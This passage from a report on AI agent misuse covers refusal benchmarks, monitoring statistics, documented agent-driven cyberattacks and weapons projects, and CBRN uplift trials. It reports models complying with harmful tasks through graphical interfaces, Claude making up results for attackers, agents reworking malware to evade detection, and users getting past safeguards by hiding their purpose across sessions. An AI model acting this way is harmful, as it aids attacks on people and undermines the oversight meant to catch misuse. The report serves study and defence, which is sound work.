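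Only four of the 40 benchmarks focus on malicious users, and 34 run in simplified sandboxes. Twenty-four measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request would get full marks. A better judge penalises both attempting harmful tasks and refusing benign ones. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, a language model reads the agent's whole trajectory and marks it as inappropriate if the agent made either error.

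### The graphical interface

Refusal also seems to depend on how the agent operates the computer. In a small pilot for the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic had an auditor model set tasks for Opus 4.6 on a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The auditor got Opus 4.6 to write, in a spreadsheet, detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. In another case, Opus 4.6 helped with the accounts of a group that was strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Some kinds of misuse in the pilot were absent or much rarer when the models interacted only through text. The earlier Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective in graphical settings.

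Anthropic repeated the finding in a sabotage report the same month, and Axios covered it for a wider audience in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In the report, Anthropic judged the risk to be low but not negligible, a judgment that mostly concerned models acting without malicious human direction.

The pilot produced alarming examples but no rates, so it cannot show how often a real user would succeed. Its findings do fit with other results. Models in 2024 refused less as agents than as chatbots, and Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of malicious coding requests but only 88.3% of malicious computer-use tasks, though the two sets contained different requests, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. One plausible reason is that models learn to refuse mainly from conversations, which look different from agent work such as editing a half-filled spreadsheet.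 If so, the problem will grow with use, since tools that control a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the recent rise in action tools that Stein measured.

The evidence on later models is less direct. Chen and colleagues' results show that misuse of agents remained possible with models released after Opus 4.6, but their headline figures do not separate misuse through the graphical interface from other misuse. Anthropic's September report covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, nearly all of which involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits Mythos's extra safeguards with greatly reducing its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The small number of cases therefore does not show that the newer models are better at recognising harm on a screen.

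### Actions, trajectories and accounts

A classifier that checks each action, like the one in Claude Code, can detect and prevent harm that never appeared in the user's request. It works best on actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as deleting a company's backups, but it would let through the Moscow buyer's emails to suppliers.

Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, a harmless session of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm (1 - 0.999^100). An error rate that would be tolerable for a chatbot could therefore interrupt almost a tenth of an agent's long jobs.

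A reviewer that sees the whole trajectory can connect a request for a quote with the briefing that explains it. People cannot read millions of long records, so another model has to do most of the reading. To check for concerning behaviour during Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and then judge the summaries. The same approach could work for detecting misuse, but a summary may leave out the detail that matters, and a review after the job is finished cannot stop it.

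Judging a trajectory is difficult even when the record is complete. R-Judge, one of the resources in Li and colleagues' review, contains 569 records of agents at work. GPT-4o recognised the risky ones with 74.4% accuracy, and most other models did little better than guessing. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better. Keeping the intermediate steps is also important. In AgentLeak, a privacy test for multi-agent systems, audits of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of the violations. Khoo and colleagues recommend building monitoring and traceability into an agent system from the start, so that its operators can find out afterwards what it did and why.

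A provider can look beyond a single trajectory by linking all the sessions on an account, and groups of accounts that seem to belong to one operation. This helps with long projects in which no single session reveals the full purpose, as in some of the weapons work in Anthropic's September report. It also helps when the content is dual-use. The same analysis by a biologist may serve a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot distinguish the two uses. It also wants to consider who the user is and where they work.

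### A hundred sessions in ten million

With any of these methods, most alerts can be false because malicious sessions are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor detects 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will catch 95 malicious sessions, miss five, and flag about 10,000 innocent ones. Only about one alert in 106 will be real, even though the monitor classifies about 99.9% of all sessions correctly.

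The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = db / (db + f(1 - b))

where b is the share of sessions that are malicious (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, improving detection hardly changes the result, while reducing false alarms changes it a lot.

| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
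| 100% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 95% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% detection, 0.001% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Reviewing every alert from the first monitor at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. A second automated check that keeps 95% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones would reduce these to about 90 real and 100 false alerts. That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but many false alarms will come from people whose honest work resembles misuse, such as security testers, and the second check is likely to wrongly flag them too.

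Linking sessions from the same account can work even better. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five of the accounts produce all 100 malicious sessions. The provider investigates an account only if at least three of its sessions raise an alarm. If false alarms are random, fewer than one innocent account is likely to reach that threshold. Each malicious account will almost certainly reach it, and would still have a 96% chance of doing so if the monitor caught only 30% of its sessions. A provider can therefore recognise an operation like the Moscow buyer's even if most of its steps look harmless.

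But if the 10,000 false alarms all come from 500 security testers and biologists who set off the monitor in every session, the same rule flags those 500 innocent accounts along with the five malicious ones. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a real problem. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Even in this suspect group, most were ordinary civilian science.

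The right response to an alert depends on these odds. If a provider automatically banned every account behind the first monitor's alerts, it would be acting on about 105 innocent sessions for each malicious one. A closer automated check barely affects an innocent user. Higher stakes also justify acting on weaker evidence. A suspicion too weak to justify pausing a purchase of solar wafers might still be reasonable grounds for pausing work that could lead to a mass-casualty weapon.

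### What monitoring costs

Some legitimate work will fail even with a good model. In Anthropic's test of harmless and dual-use prompts in Claude Code, with the added instructions, Opus 4.6 still failed on 4.4% of runs and the smaller Haiku 4.5 on 13.9%. Many of these failures affect security staff, because their daily work includes scanning networks and analysing stolen data. Interrupting an agent can also do more damage than refusing a question in a chat, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

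The more a monitor reads, the more it intrudes on privacy. An agent's trajectory can include a whole inbox, with messages from people who never agreed to any AI company's terms. A provider can also link only the sessions it has kept. Anthropic argues that some data retention is necessary to identify misuse of advanced biology capabilities. It also notes that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments cannot, and that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to its models. This access is useful for catching weapons programmes, but it also lets the company see lawful research and trade secrets. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it does not claim that they intended harm.

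A provider can limit the intrusion by having software read sessions first and showing people only those it flags, though with the first monitor in the table, people would still read about 10,000 innocent sessions. For the most sensitive work, Anthropic favours trusted access, which checks users beforehand and so removes some of the guessing about intent. This moves part of the burden to honest researchers who have no well-known institution to vouch for them.

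None of these measures helps with an open-weight model running on a user's own computer, because its maker cannot see the sessions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents built on open models were also the most likely to carry out a malicious user's request. Tighter monitoring of commercial models may therefore push some misusers towards unmonitored models that refuse less.

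## Documented attacks and weapons work carried out with agents

In March 2025, the hackers whom Anthropic caught misusing Claude were asking the chatbot for malware or fraudulent emails, then running or sending the results themselves. By September, one group had agents working inside other organisations' networks, with people stepping in for a few minutes at a time. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described this change in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

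Most of the detailed public record comes from Anthropic and covers only the users that company caught. Group labels such as GTG-1002 are also Anthropic's (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). Other companies have reported misuse too. For example, Google found malware that calls an AI model while it runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI.

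### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it secret. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods. The agent looked for poorly defended systems, helped break into them, collected passwords, and copied and sorted the victims' records. It then studied their finances to work out how much to demand and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ran from $75,000 to more than $500,000, usually with a deadline of two or three days. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say whether anyone paid.

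It is hard to tell how closely the criminal directed the operation. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be true, since an agent can carry out every stage while a person directs each one. The instruction file and ransom notes that Anthropic published are simulated, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the question.

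### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, but some coverage, including CyberScoop's, described all 30 targets as breached.

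The group built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs for sub-agents and kept records between sessions. Its tools were mostly free programs that security testers routinely use. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, finding weaknesses, breaking in, and sorting what they stole.

People picked the targets and had to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives timings for two typical stretches of work. Finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of agent work and 2 to 10 minutes of human work. Searching a database took two to six hours of agent work and 5 to 20 minutes of human work. The human share of the working time was therefore roughly 3–5%.

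Those minutes probably mattered more than their number suggests, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. A person who reviews each stage can discard such results before the next stage depends on them, as in the earlier example of a 40-hour task.

The 80–90% figure also leaves out the work of building the scaffold, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and the part that took the most human work. He told CyberScoop that without the system, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. That estimate may not be independent of the 80–90% figure, because if one operator supplies 10–20% of the effort, the whole job would take five to ten people.

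Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days and notified the authorities and affected organisations. By then, the group had probably given other teams its access to some networks, so the bans may not have ended the spying.

### The critics

Many security specialists were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders look for the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, which may have helped those firms but left everyone else unable to check the report's claims.

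Beaumont also objected that the methods were all standard and that existing products can detect them. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary but finds this worrying, because other groups could copy the operation without inventing anything.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit established companies. Anthropic does benefit when people think its models are powerful and its investigators vigilant. But Anthropic's report also describes its safeguards failing for long enough to let a spy agency's contractors or staff into several networks, which a company would have little reason to invent.

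Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could run its own. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. Later cases point to a simpler explanation, that the hackers found Claude useful. Russian and Chinese operators kept using it after the disclosure, and some criminals stole other people's access to it.

In the most serious objection, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were. Anthropic based its 80–90% estimate on its reading of request volumes and activity patterns, and published no task-by-task count. The estimate is good evidence that agents did most of the hands-on work, but it does not show how much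 worse the group would have done with conventional automation.

### An early 2026 judgement and the cases that followed

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry them out alone. The report was written with knowledge of GTG-1002, and it noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. It attributed this to agents' difficulty with long tasks. In research settings, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors without help.

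That weakness was already shrinking. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step one on a company network and a seven-step one on an industrial control system. Each time the testers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore get further with the same model by spending more on computing.

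Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several cyber operations, some of which may have been under way when the February judgement was published. The most extensive was GTG-20006, whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators mainly wanted information about Ukraine's government, its armed forces and the supply chain for military drones.

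The group's agents set up fake websites and emails, ran commands in victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it evaded them. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to detect a tool, because attackers had to rework it by hand. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, rework tools faster than defenders can respond.

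People chose each target and otherwise intervened mainly to refine the automated procedures. Some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected victims' files without human involvement. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, took the design software for a drone's vision system, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic's figure of more than 20 targeted organisations includes some that the group had only scouted or planned to attack, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having hit them all.

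The evidence here is better than for GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and two months earlier Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report supports the account of the thefts, but Anthropic is still the only source for what the agents contributed.

Anthropic found several groups of users it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. These users gave their agents general goals, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the cloud accounts of over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Another intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three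 hours. The users took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. They handled the extortion and resale themselves.

The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used them to run their own attacks, in one case for about three weeks. Using stolen keys saves the attackers money and makes their activity look like a legitimate customer's. It also makes linking an account's sessions less useful, because most sessions on a stolen account are innocent.

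Three other groups in the report divided the work between people and agents in different ways.

| Operators | What the agents did | What people did | Scale and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates (GTG-10007) | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock and gathered public intelligence on a schedule | Built the system, used its findings and took part in intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted; over a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
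| One French-speaking political activist (GTG-50029) | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped build a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and published people's details | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days | Set the limits for each target | Stole access keys, but never reached the unreleased Claude model that was the goal |

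These operations don't quite contradict the claim that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, because, according to Anthropic, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them. The explanation that agents could not sustain a long attack is now much harder to defend, since some of the operations ran for hours or days with little supervision.

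Reliability may also have been the wrong test of how useful agents were to attackers. The activist got into a third of the targets and GTG-1002 into far fewer, but both could ignore the failures, as could the thief with the 10-hour agent.

### 832 banned accounts

Single cases can mislead, because Anthropic publishes the most notable and novel ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so they are not a random sample even of the users Anthropic caught.

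Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Risk formulas in cybersecurity usually multiply such factors, so the score is zero if any one is missing. The researchers added them so that a user who had built working malware but not yet attacked anyone would still stand out.

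Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Moving between machines distinguished high-risk users better than any other technique.

Technical skill was a poor predictor of risk. Skill was itself part of the risk score, and after the researchers removed it, its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques a user employed was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The median user employed 16, which five years ago might have suggested a well-resourced and experienced group. Whether someone used the chatbot, the coding agent or a direct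 connection to the model also made no measurable difference to risk.

The number of techniques an account uses is a poor measure of its risk, as GTG-1002 shows. It received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, meaning that the group's scaffold used the result of each step to set up the next without a person in between. METR also saw early agents struggle to join steps together. If the individual steps are now easy for everyone, the remaining advantage lies in connecting them.

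The study shows that skill and the number of techniques used are poor indicators of risk. Its evidence for orchestration as an indicator is weaker. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not measure it across the 832 accounts, and their argument relies heavily on GTG-1002. The score also includes points for the model's contribution, so people who let an agent do hands-on work will tend to rank higher regardless of the damage they do.

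The Chinese group had to build its scaffold, and that was the hardest part. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, several groups were using free attack frameworks that reproduce much of the same structure. If orchestration does separate dangerous users from the rest, anyone can now get it by downloading one of these frameworks.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found more users with low or moderate skill asking for help with live attacks, which better detection alone would not obviously explain.

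### What the attackers could have done without AI

None of these reports measures uplift, the difference between what someone achieves with an AI system and what they could have achieved with the other means available. Anthropic judges that the activist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian spies each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This judgment is an experienced investigator's estimate, with no comparison group of similar attackers who worked without AI.

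The *International AI Safety Report 2026* examined whether AI could explain recent trends in cybercrime. Thefts of data and passwords rose between 2024 and 2025, but the report described AI's part in this as limited and probably secondary, while adding that some attackers would probably not have acted without it. Incident reports rarely support a firmer conclusion, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated.

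All the attacks that Anthropic describes in September 2026 used familiar methods, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones. Greater autonomy mainly reduces the skilled work each attempt takes. That changes which victims are worth attacking, because a small charity with little money is not worth a week of a skilled hacker's time but may be worth an afternoon of an agent's. The most plausible effect is therefore more attacks on more people, which a handful of case studies cannot measure.

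The record also overstates how important AI is to the average criminal, because Anthropic selects striking cases. It misses people who run open-weight models privately, since Anthropic cannot see them, and careful state groups have the strongest reasons to work that way.

### Conventional weapons

In weapons work, the agents' role looks more like a hired engineer's. Anthropic reports six cases, three of them in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In two cases, the users were gathering information or buying parts, as the Moscow procurement manager did. In the other four, users who already had expertise and access to the hardware were developing software for weapons.

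One Chinese user had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. The user then told Claude to criticise each draft as a hostile expert would, and used the objections to improve the next one. Another built 12 versions of software for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This user also ran a private model alongside Claude, so a ban from Claude would not have removed all the AI help.

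A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the software so that the drones would choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic did not report any flights. The team said it had state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. Eight of the team's nine accounts had done only ordinary freelance work, so a provider checking most of them would have found nothing wrong.

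The Yemeni group went furthest towards a working weapon. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) places the group in northern Yemen, in territory controlled by the Iran-backed Houthi rebels, though the location does not prove that its members belonged to the movement. The group had three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design.

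The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop the programs that steer and stabilise a missile in flight. It ran several agents at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through, partly because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions.

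The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours its members returned to Claude to ask why. The cause was not obvious, and the agent had to rely on them to report accurately what had happened.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group deployed a working weapon. It banned the accounts and later introduced classifiers aimed at weapons development, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs offline, without Claude.

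## Trials of whether AI advice brings people closer to mass-casualty weapons

The Yemeni group asked Claude why its rocket had failed, but nobody knows how far the group would have got without Claude. In uplift trials, researchers measure how much an AI system helps by giving similar people the same task and letting only some of them use the system. The main published trials about mass-casualty weapons tested models that only gave advice, so their results are the starting point for judging what changes when a model can also act.

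### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually recruit people with little training in the subject and divide them at random, so that the abler ones are unlikely to end up on the same side. Both groups can use the ordinary internet, because anyone planning harm already has search engines, textbooks and videos. Without that baseline, a trial would credit the model with facts that anyone can look up. The comparison group also has to work without AI, so researchers block chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show. They usually report the result as a ratio:

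uplift = success rate with AI and the internet / success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. The ratio has to be read alongside the success rates, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2.

Researchers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so every trial measures performance on a substitute task. In some trials, volunteers write a plan and experts grade it. In others, volunteers answer test questions or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

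These substitutes can give very different results for the amateur who wants to cast a bronze bell. A foundry worker might judge her plan sound, but he would be guessing how well she would handle molten metal. She might pass an exam on alloys because someone else had already worked out which questions to ask. Casting a small practice bell in a borrowed foundry would show some real skill, but not that she could find the metal, set up a workshop and cast the full-sized bell. Laboratory work tests only the part of a project that researchers can safely set up, whereas a plan can cover the whole project without testing any of it.

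### Written plans, from 15 teams to 527 people

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the best-known early trial, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large). The result is mainly of historical interest, because a trial with so few teams could reliably detect only a very large effect and the models it used are now more than three years old.

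Later trials by AI companies were also inconclusive or small. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In 2025 Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, but with only eight to ten people in each condition.

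Gupta and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published a much larger trial in July 2026, with 527 non-specialists and scenarios in all four CBRN fields. Most participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The researchers required no minimum education for the nuclear scenario. Participants consulted an unnamed, not yet released model in conversation.

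The researchers divided the participants in each field into three groups. One planned for six hours with a search engine, then spent four hours on a second day revising the plan with the model. Another used only a search engine, and the third used the model from the start. This let the researchers estimate separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

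Four to six experts from a pool of 67 graded each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Scientists judged whether the technical steps were correct and complete, and specialists in terrorism or security judged whether the rest of the plan would work. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the difference on a single measure was both statistically significant, after correction for the number of comparisons, and at least 10% of that measure's range, for new plans and for revised ones.

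Only the radiological plans met that standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The model improved some operational parts of existing chemical plans but not the science. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The model often gave good instructions even where it provided no material uplift over a search engine. Experts rated the instructions in 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans as expert level, depending on the field.

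The trial is the best evidence so far on written plans because it was large and graded blind, but its design limits what it can prove. No group revised its plan on the second day without the model, so part of the improvement in revised plans may come from four more hours of work. The researchers compared averages, which can hide gains among the few most capable users, who pose the danger. The grading may not have been fully blind, because experts could still have recognised a chatbot's style after staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me". Amazon was also testing its own model, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because they do not know which model it was.

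The most basic limit is that nobody carried out the plans. The experts estimated the chance of success by reading them, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are projections.

### Novices with expert questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Their 57 novices worked through eight sets of questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, and which was the closest thing to an agent that people were given in any of these trials.

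Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with AI, which is still a large gain.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. On one about troubleshooting virology experiments, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the result does not show that the novices had gained a virologist's expertise. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices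 with AI 25.3%, which suggests that many novices did not know when to trust the model's answer.

The AI users were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for people without AI. Someone who relies on a wrong answer early in a long project may not discover the mistake for weeks.

AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58.2%, and those with it scored 53.4%. Much of the benefit of AI elsewhere may therefore have come from finding the right source. Of the AI users, 89.6% gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

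The trial's evidence is weaker than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Only ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and some answers could be found online. Still, those flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large in seven of the eight sets.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

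A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested whether help of this kind carries over to physical work. It gave staff without laboratory experience either an AI reasoning model or the internet alone. Gupta and colleagues report that the AI group tended to do better, but each group had only five people, too few to show much.

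Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Participants used harmless materials for five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them no technical training.

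The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to receive access to the leading chat models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one later.

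That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with completion rates this low, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

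The AI group did slightly better on other measures. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025), although that difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four tasks. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

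After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The evidence therefore favours a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit.

The participants did not find the models especially useful, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive.

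The result surprised most specialists and skilled forecasters, who had predicted on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial a snapshot of AI in mid-2025 and recommends repeating such studies regularly.

The table lists the four main trials. Their results are not directly comparable because each trial measured a different kind of success.

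| Trial | Models | Participants | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Summer 2023 models, plus the web | 15 teams | Viability of written biological plans | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Early and mid-2025 chat models, plus a web-research tool | 57 novices | Answers and computer-based tasks in biology | Accuracy of about 17% with AI, 5% without |
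| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 chat models | 153 novices | Harmless laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unnamed pre-release model, used in conversation | 527 non-specialists | Expert grades for written CBRN plans | Material uplift only for radiological plans, and none after changes to the model |

### The case that skill is the barrier

These results may mean that lack of information was never the main obstacle. A novice also needs manual skill, the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, suitable materials and equipment, and often a group that can work together in secret. Researchers call the first two tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down. The popularity of YouTube fits this interpretation, since videos can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

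Two recent benchmarks also support caution about test scores. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests reasoning about laboratory procedures, found that models did worse on tasks that needed tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) scores written designs for experiments, and its creators say it does not directly measure whether models improve results in the laboratory.

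The laboratory trial probably understates these barriers. Active Site supplied the building, the equipment and a list of available materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Someone working alone would have to arrange all of that without attracting attention. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that RAND's recent recommendations include disrupting access to materials as well as to information. Steph Guerra, their lead author, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

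### The case that the barrier is falling

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite, that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They base this on examples of what models can explain rather than on a trial with users.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), they separate basic manual skills, which take days or weeks to learn, from the ability to diagnose a new kind of failure, which takes years. They point out that universities and school competitions teach the basic skills to large numbers of people. The laboratory trial gives them some support, because more than half of the novices with only the internet kept cells alive, a task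 Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for them.

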